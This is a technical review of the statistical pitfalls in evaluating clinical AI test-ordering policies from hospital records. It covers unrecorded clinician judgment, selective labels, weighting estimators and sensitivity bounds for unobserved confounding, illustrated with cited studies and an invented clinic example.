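Ghassemi, Al-Hanai and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of unrecorded judgment in clinicians' notes in *How is the Doctor Feeling?*, an MIT-led study of ten years of intensive-care records. They scored each day's notes for positive and negative wording and used Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to relate the scores to the number of imaging reports that day. After adjustment for other factors, more negative notes were associated with more imaging. The association was strongest at the start of the stay, when doctors had the least data, and held only up to a threshold. In MIT News' *Doctors rely on more than just data for medical decision making*, co-lead author Tuka Alhanai concluded that physicians "are using something that is not in the data".

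An earlier version of the work, which used about 284,000 notes from 18,807 stays, also found that the most negative notes were associated with less imaging. *Sentiment associated with ICU imaging use* gives the possible explanation that staff saw little chance of recovery for these patients. If such patients are also the hardest to diagnose, the scanned patients would be unusually easy to diagnose, and a candidate policy that scans more people would look better than it is.

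The tone scores are crude. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* says that general-purpose models have misjudged whether clinical language is positive or negative. A "negative" biopsy, for example, is usually good news. *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods* (2019) tested six ways of scoring tone on 793,725 notes. None improved early predictions of death in hospital when used in logistic regression, although they did help in a more flexible model. The MIT study paired notes with imaging from the same day, so some notes may have been gloomy because of what a scan had already shown.

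Tone can reveal confounding only if it is related to patients' health as well as to test orders. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* found that, among 27,477 intensive-care patients, more positive nursing notes went with lower odds of death within 30 days (odds ratio 0.46), after adjustment for gender, type of unit and a standard severity score. *Relationship between the sentiment of nursing notes and one-year mortality* found that sentiment was also independently linked to mortality in elderly patients with sepsis. Clinicians' impressions thus seem to contain information about health that severity scores miss. But the notes reflected these impressions, so the studies are stronger evidence against evaluations based only on coded fields and numbers than against those that also use the text.

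### What physicians knew beyond a bleeding score

A more direct way to look for private information is to compare patients who have the same recorded data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) did this for 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut at three hospitals, where physicians had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure, uses nine facts such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. Alur and colleagues counted a patient as needing admission if she later had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

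They paired patients with identical values on all nine facts and checked whether swapping the two patients' decisions would have made the decisions more or less accurate. In most pairs, a swap would not have changed accuracy because the decisions or the outcomes were the same. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions less accurate and 2 would have made them more accurate. If physicians had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, these 44 pairs should have split about evenly. The probability of a split this uneven by chance was below 0.001.

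Physicians had this extra information even though their decisions were less accurate overall. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. However, that rule would have missed about a quarter of the patients who needed admission, while physicians missed about 1%. An AI can therefore outperform doctors on average even when doctors base their decisions on facts the AI never receives, and those facts can bias an evaluation based on the doctors' records.

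One such fact is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this. Alur and colleagues point out that the patient's electronic record may not either, particularly if she has had little contact with the health system, but a physician can ask her.

The study has two limits as evidence about test ordering. It compared physicians with a score based on nine facts, so some of the physicians' extra information may have been elsewhere in the record. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that admission could also have influenced the outcome, because hospitalized patients are easier to treat urgently. They argue that this problem is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the urgent procedure. A later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), again describes suggestive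 evidence that physicians have information unavailable to the score.

### Ventilators that appear to cause deaths

Evidence from treatment decisions suggests that adjusting for a severity score and vital signs may not be enough to control for confounding. Plečko and colleagues estimated how mechanical ventilation affected deaths among the intensive-care patients who received it. They adjusted for age, sex, physiological signals and the SOFA score, which summarizes how badly a patient's organs are failing. In all three databases, ventilation appeared to increase mortality substantially.

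Plečko and colleagues call this a near-certain sign of unobserved confounding. Ventilation may harm some patients, but experts would strongly reject the idea that, on average, it harms the patients doctors chose to ventilate. More likely, doctors ventilated patients who were sicker than their recorded values indicated. This argument depends on knowing roughly what the true answer should be. A hospital evaluating a new test-ordering policy rarely knows that, so it could miss a bias of the same size. Ventilation is also a more drastic decision than a blood test, so its confounding may be worse.

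Agreement between databases did not make the estimates right, because doctors in different hospitals can respond to the same unrecorded signs, which biases their records in the same direction. Shahin and colleagues prove a related result about learned summaries of patient records. Comparing hospitals can show that either a disease doesn't work the same way at each of them or one of certain other assumptions is false, but observational data alone can't establish that the disease does work the same way.

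### Whether fuller records would be enough

A defender of these evaluations could reply that most of the evidence comes from records with little detail. Agniel and colleagues adjusted for three characteristics and Alur and colleagues for nine, while a modern hospital record can contain thousands of items and pages of notes. If a doctor was worried enough to order a test, there is a good chance that she or a nurse wrote down why.

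Clinical notes contain some of the information needed to adjust for confounding. In *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025), classifiers could use the text of notes to predict, imperfectly, cardiovascular diagnoses that acted as confounders. Doctors have good reason to write down diagnoses, but they are less likely to record a vague impression formed at the bedside. *Transfers from intensive care unit to hospital ward*, a small analysis of physicians' notes, found that senior doctors often described their thinking with phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", while trainees' notes largely lacked such descriptions. This suggests that how well notes help adjust for confounding may depend on who writes them.

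Adjusting for incomplete notes can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose the notes mention the clinic's hidden sign for half of the low-risk patients who look ill, whether or not they had the test. Adjusting for the notes would reduce the estimate only from 15.5% to 14.2%, because the 50 patients whose sign was not recorded are still much more likely to be tested than the 500 the analyst groups them with. If the notes mentioned the sign for nine in ten of the patients who look ill, the estimate would be 11.9%, which is close enough to the true value for many purposes.

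The calculation changes if doctors mention the sign only to justify an order. All 70 tested patients who look ill would then have a note saying so, but none of the 30 untested ones would. The analyst would count the 70 once each, with their 14 wrong diagnoses, and use the other 50 tested patients to represent the remaining 530 patients in the low-risk group. These 50 had one wrong diagnosis among them, so the 530 would contribute 10.6 wrong diagnoses. The estimate would be 10.5%, which is slightly too low because the 30 untested patients who look ill would be represented by tested patients who do not. Adding notes to the analysis can therefore turn a bias against the candidate policy into one in its favor.

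The analyst also has to use only notes written before the decision. A note from the end of a shift may describe a patient as worrying because the test came back abnormal. If the history included that note, the ordering model would treat a consequence of the test as a reason for ordering it.

Even perfect notes would cause a problem with overlap. If a doctor writes "sending troponin now", the probability of ordering the test is close to 1. If the record fully explained every decision, every probability would be 0 or 1, and no untested patients would be comparable to the tested ones. The estimators therefore work only if clinicians sometimes made different decisions about similar patients for reasons unrelated to health, such as a busy laboratory or a doctor's personal habits.

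## When the diagnosis is known only for patients who were tested

The estimators described so far assume that every record has a label. At the invented clinic, follow-up eventually showed who had the disease, whether or not clinicians had tested them. Many hospitals never find out whether untested patients had the disease. Doctors confirm most cancers with a biopsy, so if a patient had no biopsy, her record may not show whether sending her home was a mistake.

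### A missing input and a missing outcome

A missing test result is a missing input to the classifier, while a missing diagnosis is a missing outcome, without which the analyst can't tell whether the classifier was right. For example, a patient with chest pain may have a troponin result but no angiography, so the classifier can name a diagnosis but nobody can check it. Sometimes one test provides both the input and the diagnosis, as angiography does when the disease in question is a blocked coronary artery.

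Data have selective labels when earlier human decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether he would miss his hearing. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared an algorithm's bail decisions with judges' decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Medical statisticians have long called a version of this problem verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

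### Counting untested patients as healthy

An analyst can easily mistake an undiagnosed patient for a healthy one because their records look much alike. Suppose the clinic had no follow-up and its analyst counted all 560 untested patients as healthy, although 84 of them were ill. The analyst also blocked requests for results that weren't in the records.

| Policy | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
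|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own orders | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| Test everyone | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Test only high-risk patients | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Test nobody | 24.0% | 15.6% |

No policy in the table scores better than the clinicians' own orders. Skipping a test they ordered can count as a missed disease, but adding a test can't find one, because patients they didn't test are recorded as disease-free. Testing everyone has the same estimated error rate as current practice and uses 560 more tests, so the extra tests appear wasted.

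Recovering the missing test results would make the estimate worse. Suppose the clinic had frozen a blood sample from every patient and could run the test now. If the test is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients, it would detect about 74 of the 84 ill patients who were never tested. The analyst would count all 74 as false alarms, and the estimated error rate for testing everyone would rise to 17.5%.

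### Weighting for the missing diagnosis

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that selective labels do not determine a model's average loss without further assumptions. If one test supplies both the result and the diagnosis, the weights from earlier sections are enough, under the assumptions made there. The estimate for testing everyone is still 11%, because it does not use untested patients' labels.

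Missing labels are a bigger problem for evaluating policies that order fewer tests. When all 600 low-risk patients had labels showing who would go home ill, the semi-offline estimator used all of them to evaluate testing only the high-risk group. When only tested patients have labels, it can use just 120 of them. Each counts five times, so the 12 who are ill stand for 60, and the estimate is $(12 \times 5 + 64 \times 1.25)/1000 = 14\%$. This is still correct, but the standard error rises from 1.18 to 1.95 percentage points. Exact matching can't evaluate this policy at all, because it needs labels for untested low-risk patients and none of them has one.

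An AI that only cancels clinicians' orders is easier to evaluate. If it cancelled the 120 low-risk tests, 12 ill patients would go home undiagnosed, compared with 6 wrong diagnoses when the patients were tested. The clinic would run 120 fewer tests and make 6 more mistakes. Nothing changes for the other patients, so their missing labels don't affect this comparison, though they leave the total error rate unknown. The calculation assumes that testing has no direct effect on the patient (NDE), but it doesn't matter why clinicians ordered the tests.

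Often one test suggests a diagnosis and another confirms it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the 115 people who had a biopsy, the scan was wrong for 30, or 26%. Counting everyone else as healthy gives an error rate of 11%. Weighting each biopsied person by one over the chance of a biopsy given their scan result gives $25 \times 1.33 + 5 \times 10 = 83$ errors, or about 17%. The same weighting lowers the estimated share of cancers that the scan detects from 91% to 57%.

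When both the test result and the diagnosis can be missing, the weights multiply. Let $V = 1$ if someone confirmed the diagnosis, and let $v(H, X)$ be the probability of this given the history and the test result. For a policy that tests everyone, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A_i}{\hat e(H_i)} \cdot \frac{V_i}{\hat v(H_i, X_i)}\; C_i.$$

If clinicians test one patient in five and confirm the diagnosis for one in four of those, each complete record stands for 20 patients.

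A doubly robust correction also works for labels. *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias* (2016) credits Alonzo and Pepe with proposing one in 2005 for estimating a test's accuracy. It is the earlier formula with the test result added to the history and confirmed diagnoses in place of ordered tests:

$$\tilde C = \hat m(H, X) + \frac{V}{\hat v(H, X)}\big(C - \hat m(H, X)\big).$$

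Suppose an analyst predicts that 5% of people with a normal scan have cancer, which is 20 of the 400 people and 2 of the 40 who had a biopsy. The biopsies found 5 cancers, 3 more than predicted. Each person with a biopsy represents 10 people with a normal scan, so the correction adds $3 \times 10 = 30$ to the predicted 20, and the total is the same 50 missed cancers as before. The analyst can then use $\tilde C$ wherever the earlier estimators used the cost $C$. For the policy of testing everyone, the result is consistent if at least one of the two label models is right and at least one of the two models for the missing test results is right.

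### What the extra weight assumes

The label needs its own version of no unobserved confounding (NUC). Among patients with the same history and test result, the decision to confirm the diagnosis must be unrelated to who is ill:

$$P(V = 1 \mid H, X, Y) = P(V = 1 \mid H, X).$$

This fails if a doctor orders a biopsy because she feels a lump and doesn't record it. Statisticians have models for such cases, but *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) notes that it may be impossible to validate them, because doing so would require the missing diagnoses.

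The label also requires overlap, meaning that clinicians must sometimes confirm the diagnosis in every kind of patient, including those with normal results. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts knew. If every doctor sends a certain kind of patient home, there are no labeled patients of that kind to weight. They propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing labels. This is reasonable when doctors agree because they are right, but if they all overlook the same patients, the filled-in labels will contain the same mistake.

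Even with adequate overlap, there can be very few informative cases. In the cancer example, 5 biopsies determine 50 of the 83 estimated errors, and finding 3 cancers instead of 5 would have lowered the estimate by 20. The simulation study that the example comes from concluded that the usual corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

### When a normal heart tracing predicts disease

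*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how selective labels can make a model rank patients backwards. The model reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm blocked arteries by catheterization, the procedure used for angiography. They are likely to catheterize a patient with an alarming ECG even without other warning signs, but they catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them. Because some blockages don't show on an ECG, a normal ECG can therefore become a sign of these blockages among catheterized patients.

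Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterized patients to predict who would have a stent or bypass surgery. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterized patients. For 65,854 emergency visits with neither catheterization nor a stress test, the researchers used serious heart problems or death within 30 days as a substitute outcome, and the scores fell to between 0.38 and 0.48.

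Part of that fall may come from changing the outcome. Another model, trained to recognize unstable angina (which often leaves the ECG normal), scored 0.31 for 30-day events among untested patients, but only 0.40 for the same events among catheterized patients. The simulation avoids this problem because it uses known diagnoses. In the simulation, weighting the training data by testing probabilities estimated from the model's input alone left the AUROC at 0.38. Weighting by the true probabilities, which also depended on a sign hidden from the model, raised it to 0.64. An evaluation would need the same hidden information to compute its weights.

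A hospital knows the true testing probabilities if it sets them itself. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated alerts that advise doctors to cancel laboratory tests with predictable results. When doctors followed the alerts, only the less predictable tests left a result, which made the model's measured AUROC up to 20% too low. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random 5% of alerts and giving those tests a weight of 20, which recovered the true performance in their simulation. This works for tests that clinicians were about to order, but it provides no labels for patients they never meant to test.

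### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied testing for blocked coronary arteries without filling in diagnoses for untested patients. They used 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. For 2.9% of visits, doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization within ten days. They counted a test as positive if a stent or bypass surgery followed, which happened for 14.6% of those tested.

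Their model used 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit to predict whether a test would be positive. The table divides patients by predicted risk, using cut-offs that split the tested patients into fifths. All results come from patients who were not in the training data.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost of testing per life-year gained | Share of visits with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
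| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

By this calculation, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year. Unrecorded reasons for testing probably strengthen this conclusion. If doctors tested the low-risk patients who looked most ill, and even those patients rarely needed treatment, the untested low-risk patients would presumably have needed it less often.

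The untested high-risk patients are harder to judge. The model's predictions implied that testing them would produce 2,738 positive tests, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausible. When they added ECGs for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had seen the ECGs and used them well. Treating the original predictions as labels would have greatly exaggerated how many blockages doctors missed.

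The researchers instead looked for heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms or death in the 30 days after the visit. These events followed 1.1% of untested visits overall, below the 2% at which guidelines recommend considering a test. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. The highest-risk group held only 0.15% of untested patients, or roughly 90 visits, so its exact rate is uncertain.

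Doctors order an ECG or a troponin test on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, even for frail patients. Looking only at patients without one of these tests therefore helps exclude those whose doctors recognized the danger but considered them too frail for treatment. Among the highest-risk untested patients, the event rate was still 4.3% for those without an ECG and 6.6% for those without a troponin test. Doctors thus had useful private information but also missed patients who were in danger.

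### Shifts that test more readily

For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that patients seen by some triage teams were tested more often than patients seen by others. Which team a patient sees depends on when she arrives. For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among the other patients on her shift. They then compared patients who arrived at similar hours and on the same days of the week. Age, sex and heart-disease risk factors were similar across shifts, and predicted risk differed only slightly.

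More testing had no detectable effect on average. But in the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. This comparison avoids selective labels because death records cover both tested and untested patients. It also doesn't depend on the record showing doctors' reasons for testing or not testing, provided that patients on different shifts were equally ill.

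A team that prompts more tests might also save lives in other ways, for instance by noticing deterioration sooner. The researchers reply that such benefits should have appeared in lower-risk patients too. This is somewhat reassuring, although an attentive team could well help the sickest patients most. The design also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. And because it measures the effect of testing and treatment on survival, a hospital can't use it to estimate how many wrong diagnoses to expect from an AI.

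*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between decision-makers in another way, called contraction. The analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are known, and removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the two judges saw similar defendants, the algorithm's failure rate can then be compared with the stricter judge's. Applied to testing, contraction could evaluate an AI that orders fewer tests than the doctors who test most, but not one that tests patients whom even those doctors would not test.

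### Substitutes for the missing diagnosis

Follow-up events don't identify patients who were ill but came to no visible harm. Suppose that, among the patients the invented clinic sends home untested, 30% of the ill and 1% of the healthy have a serious event within 30 days. The 560 untested patients would have about 30 events. Counting each event as a missed diagnosis would give the clinicians an error rate of 10% instead of 15.4%. An analyst who knew both percentages could calculate that 84 cases were missed, but one who guessed 50% instead of 30% would calculate only 50.

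Records can also miss the events themselves. Apart from deaths, Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see only events that brought patients back to the same health system. The choice of patients affects the measured event rate too. Schubert and colleagues found 30-day events after 12.7% of untested visits, compared with 1.1% in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's earlier study. Schubert and colleagues' data covered only patients with an ECG, whereas the earlier study included patients with problems as minor as ankle sprains and excluded untested patients with known heart damage.

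Discharge diagnoses are available for far more patients, but doctors base them on the tests they chose to order. In EDBench-CP, Wu and colleagues grade agents against these diagnoses, and the most common one, at 7.4%, is "chest pain", which names a symptom but not its cause. An AI that correctly named a cause the doctors had missed could lose marks for it.

Expert reviewers can use the whole record, including what happened later. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses their judgments to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery when treatment decisions have left some outcomes unknown. It scores a model in the standard way on patients with a known outcome, and separately against experts' guesses for the rest, so readers can see how much depends on the guesses. However, the experts don't have the missing test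 results either, so they are likely to overlook the same subtle cases as the original doctors.

Review is also slow, and hospitals often use automated triggers to choose which records to read. Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, write that most of these triggers have low predictive value and may miss errors that their designers didn't anticipate. Reading only flagged records would create selective labels again. If reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged records, the analyst would know each record's chance of review and could weight the records accordingly, though the weights would not correct the reviewers' mistakes.

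## Bounding, detecting and reducing the bias from unrecorded reasons

When 100 of the invented clinic's low-risk patients looked ill and nobody recorded it, the estimated error rate for testing everyone was 15.5%, although the true rate was 11%. Clinicians tested 440 patients, and the diagnosis was wrong for 79 of them. The records don't show how many of the other 560 would have been misdiagnosed if tested. Any number from 0 to 560 is possible, so without further assumptions the error rate for testing everyone could be anywhere from 7.9% to 63.9%.

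The assumption of no unobserved confounding (NUC) fills this gap by treating untested patients like tested ones with the same triage rating. This implies 76 more errors, but the true number is 31. Both numbers fit the records equally well, so no analysis of the records alone can verify the assumption. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, call it untestable and often implausible.

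### Limiting the influence of hidden facts

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, replaces NUC with a weaker assumption. It allows unrecorded facts $U$ to affect test orders but limits how much they can change the odds:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e_0(H,U)\,/\,[1-e_0(H,U)]}{e(H)\,/\,[1-e(H)]} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

Here $e(H)$ is the ordering probability given the recorded history, and $e_0(H,U)$ is the probability given the hidden facts as well. The sensitivity parameter $\Lambda$ is 1 if the hidden facts don't affect the odds that a test is ordered. If it is 2, they can at most double or halve those odds.

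The correct weight for a tested patient is $1/e_0$, and rearranging the inequality gives its limits:

$$1 + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{1}{e(H)} - 1\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{e_0(H,U)} \;\le\; 1 + \Lambda\left(\frac{1}{e(H)} - 1\right).$$

*Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (2021) writes the weight in the same form. The 1 is the patient herself, and the rest is the number of untested patients she represents. A tested low-risk patient at the clinic normally represents four untested patients. With $\Lambda = 2$, she could represent between two and eight, so her weight is between 3 and 9. A tested high-risk patient's weight is between 1.125 and 1.5.

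The weights in each triage group must also sum to the group's size, because the clinic knows it had 600 low-risk and 400 high-risk patients. To find the highest possible error rate, the analyst gives patients with wrong diagnoses the largest weight allowed in their group. The 15 low-risk errors then count as $15 \times 9 = 135$. The other 105 tested low-risk patients represent the remaining 465, or about 4.4 each, which is within the limits. The 64 high-risk errors count as $64 \times 1.5 = 96$, so the total is 231 errors per thousand patients. With the smallest weights, the total is $15 \times 3 + 64 \times 1.125 = 117$, the lowest possible.

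| Sensitivity parameter | Low-risk errors | High-risk errors | Error rate for testing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NUC) | 75 | 80 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 45 to 135 | 72 to 96 | 11.7% to 23.1% |
| 4 | 30 to 255 | 68 to 128 | 9.8% to 38.3% |
| No limit | 15 to 495 | 64 to 144 | 7.9% to 63.9% |

With a parameter of 2, the range doesn't include the true 11%, so a range based on too small a parameter can be wrong, just as a single estimate can. A parameter of 4 gives a range that includes 11% but is too wide to help most hospitals.

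The right parameter for this clinic depends on how the analyst defines the hidden fact. Doctors tested 70% of the low-risk patients who looked ill, compared with 20% of the low-risk group as a whole, so looking ill multiplied the odds of a test by 9.3. In Tan's original version, the hidden fact is the outcome itself. Doctors tested 15 of the 30 low-risk patients whose diagnosis would be wrong after a test, so the odds of a test for these patients were 1 to 1, four times the group's odds of 1 to 4. A parameter of 4 is therefore large enough for Tan's version. It is smaller than 9.3 because looking ill is an imperfect guide to whose diagnosis will be wrong.

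*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) presents an earlier method that does not fix the size of each group. With a parameter of 2, it would give a range of 8.1% to 27.7% at the clinic. This range includes 11% only because the method allows weights that cannot be right. At the lower end, low-risk patients make up 68% of the weighted group instead of 60%. The paper's main contribution was to account for sampling error by resampling the patients. Tan's 2006 method did not account for sampling error, and neither do the ranges in the table, so a real analysis would report wider ranges.

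When many facts are recorded, groups of patients with identical records are too small to constrain one by one. Dorn and Guo proved that, for each end of the range, the analyst only has to balance one function of the history, so that its weighted average among tested patients matches its average among all patients. For the upper end, this function is the cost that a share $\Lambda/(\Lambda+1)$ of tested patients with that history do not exceed. If the analyst estimates it badly, the range becomes too wide, not too narrow. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) gives a doubly robust version, which also requires this function to be correct.

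### Doubly robust bounds

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) studies algorithms evaluated on data with selective labels, with medical testing as one example. It limits how much outcomes differ between tested and untested patients, instead of how much unrecorded reasons influence the decision to test. The analyst might assume that untested patients, if tested, would have a wrong diagnosis between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times as often as tested patients with the same history. Rambachan and colleagues argue that it can be hard to judge how unrecorded reasons affected past decisions. A doctor may find it easier to say whether untested patients would have a wrong diagnosis twice as often.

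For the policy of testing everyone, their upper bound can be written as

$$\hat J^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[A_i C_i + \Gamma\left((1-A_i)\,\hat m(H_i) + A_i\,\frac{1-\hat e(H_i)}{\hat e(H_i)}\,\big(C_i - \hat m(H_i)\big)\right)\right],$$

and the lower bound has $1/\Gamma$ in place of $\Gamma$. The first term is the cost among tested patients, which the records show. The part in large brackets is a doubly robust estimate of the cost among untested patients. At the clinic, these come to 79 and 76 errors, so $\Gamma = 2$ gives $79 + 2 \times 76 = 231$ and $79 + 76/2 = 117$. In this example, the range is the same as in the marginal sensitivity model. A parameter of 2 therefore means that untested patients would have had between half and twice the error rate of tested patients with the same triage rating. Among low-risk patients the true ratio was a quarter.

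If the analyst predicts a 10% error rate for everyone, the formula still gives 76. The model predicts 56 errors among the 560 untested patients, and the weighted correction adds 20. Rambachan and colleagues show that the error in the estimated bounds depends on the product of the two models' errors, as in ordinary doubly robust estimation. In one set of simulations with 5,000 records and 500 variables, their method's error in an upper bound on predicted risk was 1.9% larger than if the true models had been known, compared with 18.4% larger for a simpler method without the correction. Neither method protects against choosing too small a $\Gamma$.

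### Choosing the parameter

Instead of choosing one value for the parameter, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. At the clinic, the lower bound on the error rate of testing everyone falls to the doctors' error rate of 14.5% when the parameter is only 1.15. A hospital that rejected the policy would be assuming that unrecorded facts change the odds of a test by less than 15%, and few doctors would accept that assumption.

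Comparisons between policies can be more precise than their separate ranges suggest. With a parameter of 2, testing only high-risk patients has an error rate of 13.2% to 15.6%, which lies within the range for testing everyone. But both policies test the high-risk group, so any uncertainty about that group cancels when the analyst subtracts one error rate from the other. Testing everyone could have an error rate from 1.5 percentage points lower to 7.5 points higher. The apparent advantage of testing only high-risk patients disappears at a parameter of 1.33.

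To judge which values are plausible, analysts often leave a recorded variable out of the ordering model and measure how much the odds of a test change. Without the triage rating, every patient at the clinic has a 44% chance of a test. Knowing that a patient is high-risk raises this to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 5.1. If hidden facts could matter as much as the rating, the error rate would be between 9.4% and 45.2%. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds this comparison into the method by limiting unmeasured confounding to a chosen multiple of measured confounding.

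The quality of the comparison depends on the variable chosen for it. Looking ill changed the odds by a factor of 9.3 among low-risk patients, so it mattered more than the triage rating. An analyst who used a less important variable, such as age, might have settled on a parameter below 2. Asking the clinicians who placed the orders is therefore also worthwhile, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues advise for sequential decisions.

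Recent methods allow more detailed assumptions. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) lets the limits depend on recorded characteristics. If high-risk patients follow a strict protocol, the analyst might use a parameter of 1 for them and 4 for low-risk patients, which narrows the clinic's range to between 11.0% and 33.5%. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) adds a second parameter for cases where overlap fails as well. For example, some patients may be too unstable to go to the scanner, and nobody may have recorded this. Their true odds of a scan are zero, which no finite $\Lambda$ allows.

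### Hidden reasons over several decisions

The effects of small hidden influences can multiply when doctors make many decisions about the same patient. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that is easy to adapt to testing. Suppose half of patients have a hidden sign, and the final diagnosis is wrong for exactly those patients, whatever tests they receive. Every policy has a true error rate of 50%. Doctors order each of ten tests for 59% of patients with the sign and 41% of those without it. Among patients who receive all ten tests, those with the sign outnumber the others by 32 to 1. The estimated error rate is therefore 97% for ordering every test and 3% for ordering none.

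The bounds widen just as quickly. If the recorded ordering probability is one half at each step and $\Lambda = 2$, each factor in the weight can range from 1.5 to 3. After ten steps, the weight can be anywhere from 58 to 59,049, compared with 1,024 if the recorded probabilities are correct.

Namkoong and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that hidden facts affect only one decision, at a known step. Their example is sepsis. The first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses, while later decisions follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation, they compared policies that did and did not start with antibiotics. Their bounds could still tell the two policies apart up to a parameter of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simple adjustment of the weights. (Their parameter compares two patients with the same history, so it is usually larger than $\Lambda$.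 For the clinic's low-risk patients who do and don't look ill, it would be 21.)

Some testing may fit this pattern, such as testing under a chest-pain protocol that determines every order after the first. But a doctor who is worried about how a patient looks at 9 am may still be worried at noon, and the later orders would then be confounded too. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) derives bounds for cases where hidden facts can affect every decision.

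The effects of smaller changes in practice are easier to bound. If the clinic's doctors kept all their current tests and added 15 per thousand patients, the error rate could change by at most 1.5 percentage points, regardless of what the doctors saw but didn't record. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) develops formal bounds for small changes in the odds of treatment, but leaves a practical estimator for repeated decisions to future work.

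### Reasons recorded for only some patients

Sometimes the reason for an order is recorded for some patients and missing for others. These data are missing not at random (MNAR), but an analyst may still be able to recover the policy value without a sensitivity parameter.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a blood test and half of them have a high result. A faulty connection loses 200 results at random before they reach the database, but doctors have already read them on a bedside device. Doctors order a scan for 80% of patients with a high result and 20% of those with a low one. The diagnosis from the scan is wrong for 30% of patients with a high result and 10% of those with a low one, so scanning everyone would have an error rate of 20%. Among the 200 patients without a recorded result, doctors scanned 80 with a high result and 20 with a low one. Because half of these 200 patients were scanned,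 an analyst might give each scanned patient a weight of 2. This gives an estimate of 52 errors if all 200 were scanned, when the correct number is 40, and raises the estimated error rate for all 1,000 patients to 21.2%.

The block-conditional model, which von Kleist and colleagues apply to test ordering, avoids this error by using only complete records. The weight is

$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{every test recorded at step } t\}}{P\big(\text{every test recorded at step } t \mid \text{earlier results, all recorded}\big)}.$$

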